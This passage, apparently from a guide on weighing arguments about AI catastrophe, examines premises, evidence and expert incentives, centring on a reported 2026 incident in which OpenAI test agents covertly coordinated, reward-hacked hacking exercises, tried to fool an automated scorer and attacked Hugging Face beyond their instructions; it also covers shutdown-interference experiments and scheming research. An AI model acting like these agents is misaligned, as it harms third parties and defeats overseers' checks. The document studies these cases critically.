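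Some critics object that splitting an event into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this the Multiple Stage Fallacy, and Carlsmith takes the problem seriously. People dislike giving very high probabilities, and someone who never goes above 90% will give any event she divides into ten steps a chance of at most 35%, even if it is certain. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance, but the second follows the first nine times out of ten. The chance of both is 45%, but someone who treated them as unrelated would say 25%. The catastrophe could also happen even if some of the premises are false. Carlsmith agrees that this makes the product of his probabilities a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two to it.

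He replies that using fewer steps has its own danger, because a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some events do require many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as a series of ways things could go well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding this type of catastrophe. He admits that these checks are weak, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. They would be more convincing if done by somebody who had never seen his figures.

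The bias can also favour the alarmed side. Somebody who lists ten things that humanity must get right to survive, and gives each a 90% chance, will conclude that humanity probably won't survive. A reader can check which outcome the author has divided into steps, then redo the calculation with the opposite outcome divided instead.

### The checkpoints argument

Reassuring arguments can be broken into premises in the same way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three of them from newspapers, blogs and interviews. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers, but the paper sets out each premise, so readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

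According to the checkpoints argument, a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several points at which they could stop it. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. Because people can intervene at each checkpoint, the argument goes, they can prevent the disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker put the shortest version as "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious users.

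The conclusion is only that people *can* prevent the disaster. Anyone who finds it reassuring is also assuming that they *will*, which requires two more premises: people will recognise a checkpoint when they reach it, and enough of them will agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. New abilities have surprised the developers of AI models, who still understand little of how their systems work. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. A layperson can check that last fact, and should also check what the laboratories have done since.

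Their case against the later checkpoints is weaker. They define a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, and infer that it could hack its way to weapons, copy itself widely and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. Whether a real system could do all this is a causal question, which a definition can't settle. They also say that a superintelligence would probably find resources without human assistance, but several of their examples, such as trading on financial markets and manipulating public opinion, still depend on people. LeCun could argue that this dependence would help people keep control. Yampolskiy would presumably reply that people who have been deceived aren't in control.

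Multiplying the chances of failure at each checkpoint can also mislead. If people had a 50% chance of failing at each of the five, and the failures were unrelated, they would fail at all five only about 3% of the time. But the same commercial pressure or skilful deception could defeat people at every checkpoint, which would make the chance of total failure closer to 50% than to 3%. Anyone reassured by the number of checkpoints needs a reason to think the failures would be unrelated.

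## Testing a framework against evidence

Splitting an argument into premises shows which ones matter, but somebody still has to find out whether they are true. Although a layperson usually can't do the experiments, she can check whether an event that people offer as proof of a framework supports it.

Suppose two neighbours disagree about why a dog got out of its garden. One thinks the dog is determined to escape, while the other thinks it is placid and its owner is careless with the gate. The empty garden doesn't settle the disagreement, because both neighbours would expect it. If they find the gate shut and a hole under the fence, the first neighbour's theory looks much better, especially if she predicted last month that the dog would dig.

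The same reasoning leads to five questions about any event that is supposed to confirm a framework:

1. What should not happen if the framework is right? If it fits every possible event, no event can support it.
2. What did people with a rival framework expect?
3. Did anyone put the prediction on record before the event?
4. How much likelier is the event under one framework than under the other? This is the likelihood ratio again.
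5. Does the evidence come from the conditions that the claim is about? A dog that escapes from a kennel with no fence tells the neighbours little about the garden.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good case to practise on, because people on both sides have used it and two detailed reports on it appeared in August 2026.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges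 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that no human directed this.

Many of the exercises were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found 198 exercises, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These were 22% of the total but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board.

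Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Within hours the agents could work out the flags without solving the exercises. But they had found the published description of ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, and METR concludes that most of them attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

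### What each framework predicted

In the strictest form of the tool framework, AI does only what its user asks, so an agent told to use one weakness in one program should not attack another company's servers. Agents did make such an attack, so this version of the framework failed. METR found that the instructions were clear about the limit and that the agents' written reasoning often acknowledged it. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

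But few people hold the strict version. Most of those who see AI as a tool also expect harm from careless users and faulty products, and a company that leaves a dangerous product running without enough supervision fits that expectation well. Rogge gave this kind of explanation. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove safeguards to measure its models' capabilities, but argues that OpenAI should then have relied more on other controls. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sees the incident as more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would like an account of it in the dry style of an air-crash report.

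The agent framework's prediction was published a year earlier, in a paper that criticised the evidence for it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined the claim that AI systems may be "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals that their makers did not intend. They wrote that scheming systems might, among other things, pursue such goals even against explicit instructions and hide what they were doing. They thought this possible in theory, partly because systems that learn from rewards often find unintended ways to earn them. Because they were sceptical, they are unlikely to have worded the prediction to help the alarmed side, but it was loose, with no date or probability.

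People who take loss of control seriously saw the break-in as confirmation. Cotra thought it was more than halfway to a takeover, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But they should also say what would have surprised them. If instrumental convergence applied to each agent separately, one would expect the agents to protect themselves. METR found several that did the opposite, running experiments likely to ruin their own attempt so that other agents could learn about the scorer. One could reply that many copies of one model with similar tasks behave like a single large agent, which can lose a few parts without much harm. That may be true, but it would be more convincing if the people who say it had predicted this behavior.

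Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" is harder to test with this event. Their essay listed accidents and misalignment among the risks of AI, so an accident in a laboratory doesn't contradict it. They don't expect AI to transform society faster than people can adapt, but the break-in doesn't test that prediction, because it happened in a company's internal tests, before the stage at which products spread. Anyone who treats the break-in as a refutation is making the same mistake as the readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing. The break-in may be relevant to their remedy, resilience, because the agents went from running their first commands on a Hugging Face server to broad control of several groups of servers in about a day, which gave defenders little time to react. Hugging Face had shut them out by 13 July and told the public on 16 July.

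### Why the agents' apparent motive matters

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data, and that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" but was "just completing a task". METR's report a month later revised both claims. Most of the agents already had a way to get the answers, and the agents' reasoning shows that many of them recognised the attack as outside their task.

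METR analysed 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. An agent could have several motives: 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, while 66 were after passwords or computing infrastructure more generally. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's account, published the same day, names looking up solutions as a primary driver, so the two organisations differ somewhat. "Motive" here summarises what the agents wrote and did, and using the word doesn't require believing that they have wishes.

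Stealing an answer key is a forbidden way of doing the task, and the user could prevent it by keeping the key somewhere safer. But an agent that already has the answer and targets the scorer is interfering with how people find out what it did. The agent framework gives a reason to expect this, because a system that aims for a high score can benefit from influencing whatever assigns the score. The general interest that 66 agents had in passwords and infrastructure also fits instrumental convergence fairly well. METR's finding therefore favours the agent framework more than Fortune's earlier account did.

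The evidence also counts against the most alarming interpretation. METR found that the agents reasoned a great deal about how to fool automated checks but very little about how to avoid being noticed by humans. Some agents held back on ethical grounds. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because this would have meant manipulating a real person. But at most six agents considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none did. This looks more like indifference to people than hostility towards them, though the effect on Hugging Face was much the same either way.

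METR has doubts about its own analysis. There was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail and can't rule out that the model misled them. The 60% figure is therefore rough, and the account may change again. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that such changes are acceptable as long as organisations date their corrections, since readers can then see what the organisations knew at each point. Readers also need those dates to answer the third question.

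### How far the break-in should change someone's mind

Suppose a reader choosing between the agent and tool frameworks gives the agent framework a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks something like the break-in had a 60% chance of happening if the agent framework is right. (All these figures are invented.) The table shows how much her updated odds depend on the chance she gives such an event if the tool framework is right.

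| Rival explanation | Chance of the event under the rival | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the agent framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does only what its user asks | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| AI is a powerful tool, and its makers were careless | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| The same, but the event includes the details METR found | 20% | 3 | 43% |

People who call the break-in decisive are often using the first row. The other two rows are fairer because they use the version of the tool framework that people defend. In the last row, she thinks carelessness alone would less often lead to agents cooperating in secret and working on the scorer. (The agent framework's 60% stays the same to keep the example simple.) Even then, the break-in only makes it more probable that some present AI systems pursue goals against their instructions. She would need much more evidence to conclude that future systems will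 kill everyone.

The break-in is also weak evidence about what a chatbot will do to its customers, because none of the agents ran a model in the form that customers use. About 95% of them ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, but with its filters against hacking switched off. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not test this, but thought that the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

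The incident is much better evidence about whether AI companies can contain the models they are testing, because OpenAI was trying to contain the models involved. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled and access to the internet. The programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*) quotes the institute's technical paper, which covers 122 attempts at hacking exercises between 25 and 28 July. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. All of them failed, and the institute knows of no harm. Cyber Daily adds that the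 19 actions came from 10 of the 122 runs, about 8%.

This second case makes it harder to attribute everything to one company's mistakes. It also provides a frequency, since the institute found no such action in 112 of its 122 runs. A frequency is hard to calculate for the OpenAI case because tens of thousands of agents were running and many influenced each other.

But the two cases are not fully independent, because the institute was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, again with safeguards disabled. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agents had deliberately been given internet access, and nobody had explicitly told them what they were not allowed to do there. Somebody who thinks of AI as a tool could say that the user forgot to specify the limits, so the institute's tests are weaker evidence of disobedience than the OpenAI case. To separate the explanations, researchers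 could repeat the exercises with clear limits for half of the agents, and with the usual safeguards switched on for half of each group.

### Lessons from teaching apes to talk

Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the same institute, mainly warn in their paper against reading too much into this type of evidence. They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned more than a thousand signs. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs but only repeated a request for an orange. Funding for ape language research soon collapsed.

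Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the scheming research, though they don't think that all four apply to every study.

The first is that it depends too much on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get him to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

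They also complain that many studies have no proper comparison. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The result may show only that models follow instructions.

Their third criticism is that researchers lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. A model told to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down may waver between the two instructions. It might waver in the same way between two desserts if told to recommend one and given information that the other was better, although only the shutdown case sounds sinister.

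Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply more about a model's mind than the results show. A convincing performance as a gangster isn't evidence that the actor wants to commit crimes.

They answer several objections they expect from other researchers. One is that AI systems are improving quickly, whereas apes were not. They grant that the analogy fails here, and that it is sometimes right to publish early results. Another is that the stakes are so high that people should accept weaker evidence of scheming. They reply that letting the stakes affect how one judges the evidence leads to groupthink. This seems right about belief, but people can still take precautions, as they do when they leave a building because of a fire alarm they think is probably false.

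A third objection is that models capable of scheming are dangerous even if they have no tendency to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the danger is very different if the models are fully compliant, because people can tell them what to do. The July break-in weakens this reply, at least for models under reduced safeguards, because the agents ignored their instructions.

Some of the criticisms also don't apply to the break-in. Nobody wrote a fictional scenario to tempt the agents, and METR could count hundreds of agents instead of relying on one striking example. But there was no comparison group, and the evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which Summerfield and colleagues warn may only partly reflect how a model reaches its output. Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that phrases such as "sacrificed themselves" in one popular account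 make the agents seem too human.

Another explanation to rule out is that many agents joined the attack simply because they thought they had been told to. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on some tasks, and METR notes that agents may have taken requests on the message board as instructions. METR found that an assignment from another agent was among the motives of 25 of the 100 agents it analysed. This helps to explain why agents joined, but not why the first ones started cheating.

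### "We can always switch it off"

The same questions apply to reassuring claims, the most common of which is probably that people can always switch AI off. A single failure would refute the literal claim, and no number of successes could prove it. A fairer version is that the people running an AI system will be able to stop it before it does serious harm, which requires at least four things to be true.

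| What has to be true | What would support it | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices in time | Staff quickly catch misbehaviour in unannounced drills | Misbehaviour goes on for weeks | Mixed: about three days at the UK institute, over two months at OpenAI |
| The system obeys the command to stop | It stops even when this means failing its task | It blocks or delays the command | Some models interfered with shutdown in an experiment, for disputed reasons |
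| Stopping it in one place is enough | The operator controls every computer it runs on | Copies keep running elsewhere | The July attack faded after many of the runs at OpenAI ended |
| People are willing to stop it | Companies halt valuable work at the first serious warning | They restart before they understand the problem | Mixed: the UK institute ended its tests promptly, OpenAI restarted after two days |

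Noticing was the main problem at OpenAI. According to the company's timeline, an agent left a message for others on 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams saw some of this activity later that month. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the company opened a security investigation the next day. It wiped the message board while removing some of the weaknesses, and approved the restart of its tests on 7 July. Agents had built a new board by the following day. The company began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. OpenAI says the people leading the July investigation didn't understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed and failed to act on several warnings.

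The UK institute did better. It discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the activity started, began an investigation within an hour, and ended the tests.

The evidence that systems obey a command to stop is weaker. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which models were solving maths problems when they received a request to shut down. Some of them overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit instructions not to. The dessert example casts doubt on this type of result, because the models had two conflicting tasks. A better experiment would make clear which instruction has priority and would include a harmless conflict for comparison. If models followed the priority instruction in the harmless case but still resisted shutdown, the result would be much more worrying.

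None of this evidence comes from a system that was both trying to avoid shutdown and good at it. The agents in July were focused on a scorer and hardly seem to have considered the people who could stop them. So people can stop today's agents once they decide to, though in the more serious case they decided late. Applying the same conclusion to superintelligence requires a further argument that a system will still be easy to stop when it is more capable than its operators and has a reason to resist.

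### Can anyone test a claim about catastrophe?

Khlaaf would say that much of this effort is misplaced, because nobody can confirm or refute a claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. According to udn, she adds that there is no concrete example of how superintelligent AI would do this. The newsletter Big Technology similarly calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that adding a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics. Yet it also describes the Hugging Face break-in as a glimpse of what people fear. Both points can be right, since an event may make a danger more plausible without showing how large it is.

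Khlaaf is right about the claim taken by itself, because people can't wait for the final outcome to settle it. If the chance of extinction within the next decade really is 10%, humanity will probably survive the decade, just as it would if the chance were zero. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to count it as evidence for Hubinger's warning.

But the claim depends on premises with earlier consequences that people can test. If AI systems tend to seek resources and evade controls, we should see this in systems too weak to threaten humanity. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are also testable in principle. Udn reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks December 2028 is the earliest it might appear. If it appeared in 2027, or still hadn't by 2040, people would learn something about the reasoning behind such forecasts.

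A successful intermediate prediction supports the final claim only to a limited extent. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 5%, and thinks that one necessary step, AI agents seriously disobeying their instructions, has a 50% chance of ever happening. If she becomes certain that it has happened, her estimate of the overall risk should double to 10%. It should go higher only if she also learned something from the event about the later steps, such as whether people could regain control.

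The alarmed side also has to say in advance which results would make it less worried. For example, researchers could give each new generation of models additional impossible exercises, with the same weak safeguards. If more capable models increasingly reported that the exercise was impossible and stopped, without special training for this test, the agent framework would lose support. Anyone who then said that the models were only hiding their intentions should explain what other evidence could change their mind.

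Reassuring claims often have the same fault. People can dismiss any laboratory incident by saying "It was only a test", but the claim becomes a useful prediction if it means that agents with their normal safeguards won't do such things. Outsiders could test OpenAI's statement about its product safeguards by running those safeguards on the July records and measuring how early they raise an alarm. Someone who insists that AI is only a tool can say what an AI system would have to do to change their mind. If nothing would, Khlaaf's objection applies to them too.

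The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has made a reassuring claim that is easier to test. According to udn, it argues that AI could not directly cause the use of nuclear weapons because the systems that control them have strict safeguards, as long as defence officials don't bring AI into the management of those weapons. A layperson can't judge the safeguards, but she can follow the news about whether that condition still holds. RAND also warns that AI-made disinformation could indirectly lead to nuclear war by convincing leaders that an enemy is about to attack, so the claim offers reassurance about only one of the ways AI could contribute to such a war.

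## Which experts are relevant, and what they stand to gain

Judging RAND's claim about nuclear weapons requires knowledge of how armies guard them, which even a brilliant programmer may lack. A layperson deciding whose word to take therefore needs to know what an "AI expert" is an expert in, and what that person would gain from being believed.

### One warning, several fields

In September 2026 Hinton told members of the US Congress that there may be only a year left to put safeguards in place before people lose control of AI completely, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. He added that AI now designs better AI, that many researchers expect superintelligence within a few years, and that development must slow down. His warning relies on several claims, and different specialists know the most about each one.

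| Part of the warning | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|
| AI is already improving AI | People who build models |
| Superintelligence could arrive within a few years | Forecasters, people who build models, and economists who study how fast investment can grow |
| Such systems would take control from people | Researchers who study how AI systems fail |
| People could not contain them | Security specialists |
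| New laws within a year would help | Specialists in law and government |

Hinton is known for his research on neural networks, the type of software behind today's AI, so his experience is most relevant to the first row. Someone who rejects the warning may need fewer kinds of expertise. If a security specialist could show that people will always be able to contain such systems, she wouldn't need to know when they will arrive.

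### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. His examples include the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) argues that such questions tempt experts to trespass by passing judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills to interpret it. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

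An expert who trespasses on another field might argue that the field has no relevant evidence, that his own field's evidence settles the question, or that his skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely work. Skills do carry over when the new task is very similar to the old one. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than other boys to hit an underwater target after its depth changed. But children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar sums on paper at school.

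People can also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. Experimenters asked schoolchildren how old the captain was if his ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and about three quarters gave a number. One boy explained that he "only had to add". Adults can make the same mistake about superintelligence. An engineer may treat it as another product to debug, while a philosopher may treat it as the perfectly rational agent from a thought experiment.

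Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field, work with people from it, or give confident answers only to the part of the question that belongs to their own field. They can also make their claims conditional. For example, a neural network researcher who says, "If the forecasters are right about the date, today's safety methods won't be ready," is asking her audience to trust her only about the methods.

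Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* challenges this standard by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. In AI, counting only alignment researchers would probably favour people who were already worried, and counting only people who build advanced models would favour employees of the companies that sell them. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that the trespasser knows how and to whom to defer. Their standard seems better here, because nobody is an expert in all the relevant fields and a strict ban on trespassing would silence everyone.

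### Hinton and LeCun

A layperson can look for signs of good deference and other good habits. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes three things to assess about a scientist, using only a school education and a web search:

- Expertise is whether she is in a position to know. Anderson ranks people on eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers and finally leaders of the field. She thinks that their testimony should gain weight especially steeply over the top three levels.
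- Honesty is whether she says what she believes without misleading anyone. Conflicts of interest, faked data, selective statistics and persistent misrepresentation of opponents all count against her.
- Epistemic responsibility is whether she answers to other experts. It is a bad sign if she avoids peer review, goes to the press before making her case to specialists, or repeats a claim that others have refuted without replying to them.

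Anderson applied these criteria to climate change, where they worked well. One survey found that 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change thought human activity contributed significantly to warming. Another study found that unconvinced researchers had published about half as much as convinced ones.

The criteria are much less decisive for Hinton and LeCun, who with Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents and isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Both men are on Anderson's top level as neural network researchers. They are outsiders in forecasting, security and government, though their knowledge of AI is useful there.

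Some of LeCun's and Hinton's claims are closer to their own field than others. LeCun argues that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026), and few people are better qualified to have an opinion on that. Hinton says that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). His claim is about the behavior of systems much more capable than today's, and neither man has been able to study one.

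LeCun has the clearer conflict of interest. He left Meta to build "world models", according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). When he criticised language models in Paris in September, he presented his own rival design as the better route. So the claim he is best qualified to make would also benefit his company, AMI Labs. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, according to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*. That removed one conflict of interest, but both men have defended their positions in public for years and would be embarrassed to be wrong.

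Hinton's best defence against a charge of trespassing is probably that he has worked with people from other fields. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a 2024 *Science* article on extreme AI risks that Hinton wrote with Bengio and 23 others, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Ballantyne recommends roughly this kind of collaboration. But the article appeared two years before Hinton's warning to Congress, so his co-authors haven't vouched for the claim that there may be only a year left.

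Both men have also described the Hugging Face break-in in ways that don't quite fit METR's findings. LeCun told Forlini that the agents' sandboxes, the sealed environments for testing them, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". But METR had reported five weeks earlier that agents often acknowledged exceeding their instructions. Hinton said that the agents tried to mislead researchers about their actions, according to Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*. In METR's account, the agents were trying to mislead automated checks, not people.

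Each could partly defend what he said. The sandboxes did leak, and someone who fools a researcher's automated check is indirectly misleading the researcher. By Anderson's criteria, one loose description is a small fault. It would become serious if either man kept repeating the description without replying to METR's findings.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement when experts haven't reached a consensus. For AI risk, this shouldn't mean acting as if there were no danger, because that would be taking LeCun's side.

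People may also apply the criteria unfairly without noticing. Anderson describes a study in which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed people the photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate scientists. When these scientists called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted them as trustworthy experts, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same scientists called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second accepted them. A reader could guard against this by deciding which credentials matter before she learns what the expert thinks.

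### What 111 AI experts knew about AI safety

Knowing how to build AI doesn't guarantee knowing the arguments about its dangers. Severin Field tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He received 111 responses (about 10%). About two thirds of the respondents whose occupation he reports were academics.

Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety. The terms were alignment, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people), and coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed).

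| Term | Knew it well or a fair amount | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. Safety researchers, in turn, were less familiar than the other groups with some machine learning terms, such as Markov random fields, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on each other.

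Field describes two clusters of opinion. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who agreed that future AI will be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn AI off. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people tended to expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

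Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. They may think the risks are exaggerated but still worth some researchers' attention.

People who knew the safety terms were more worried on average. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If he is right, a layperson should give less weight to sceptics who don't know the arguments.

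But concern could also lead people to read the literature. People who know which planet rules each sign of the zodiac are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, mainly because believers are the ones who bother to learn it. In the same way, a researcher who fears that AI will escape control has a reason to read about instrumental convergence, while one who finds the idea silly does not. People can also accept the idea without having studied it. 51% of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although far fewer knew the usual term for the argument.

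Field's results can't settle which explanation is right. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. He also randomly assigned people one of four short readings: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. If knowledge produces concern, the warnings should have had some effect, but he found no clear change. This is only weak evidence that knowledge doesn't produce concern, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per reading.

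The survey's sample was small and people chose whether to respond, so the percentages may not be typical of AI experts. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Their average answers to all nine opinion questions are multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. Recruiting even a few people through a safety programme makes a link between knowledge and concern more likely to appear in the results, since they would tend to have both.

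Respondents' wishes also matched their beliefs about whether people can control AI. Those who wanted human-beating AI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 for agreement that people can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. It makes sense to welcome a technology you think is controllable, but some people may have decided that AI is controllable because they want it.

### Are the warnings marketing?

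Money can also influence what people believe or say. Critics often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. According to NDTV, the investor Michael Burry suggests that the companies may want an excuse because progress has slowed, or may want higher valuations before they sell shares to the public. Readers can partly check the first explanation, which would be much less plausible if new models kept improving quickly.

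A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that LeCun worries less about extinction than about large technology companies influencing the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $100 million a year. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but all of it for a start-up with $100 million. LeCun has an interest in this argument too, because his own company is a new competitor, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

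The newsletter Big Technology rejects the charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing, mainly because the companies have to grow quickly to justify their valuations, while the warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses. LeCun seems to agree about the effect, since he calls talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". This is good evidence that the warnings hurt the companies, but weaker evidence about why companies make them, because a company could have expected to gain and miscalculated. It would be more telling if they kept warning people after the harm to their business had become obvious.

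Employees have different incentives from their companies. An employee who warns the public may lose a salary and a career in the industry, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his warning became famous. But Big Technology notes that people who speak out can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

A company's response to specific proposals is a better test of its motives than its general statements of concern. Hinton told NDTV that AI companies say they want regulation, but that "if you suggest any particular regulation, they don't want it". If he is right, their calls for regulation are weak evidence that they fear AI. It would be stronger evidence if a company supported a rule that hurt it more than its rivals, or stopped profitable work before anyone forced it to. A leading company's support for an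 industry-wide slowdown is weaker evidence, because the slowdown could preserve its lead.

### What the others stand to gain

AI companies are not the only people in this debate with something to gain.

| Who | What they could gain | What it could lead them to say |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | More sales if development continues at full speed | There is no need to slow down |
| Researchers with a rival design | Money and staff for their own approach | Today's AI is a dead end, so it isn't dangerous |
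| Campaign groups | Donations and influence while people are worried | The danger is large and close |
| Authors and commentators | Readers, who like both frightening claims and confident debunking | Either extreme |
| Investors | Profits if AI shares rise, or if they fall and the investor has bet against them | Whatever moves the price their way |
| Charitable funders | Confirmation that they chose an important problem | The problem they fund is serious |

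*'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's predictions. Hinton says that Huang has "a large financial interest" in not slowing down AI because he wants to sell more chips. Anyone in Huang's job would have that interest, but it doesn't show whether his criticisms of Hinton are good or bad.

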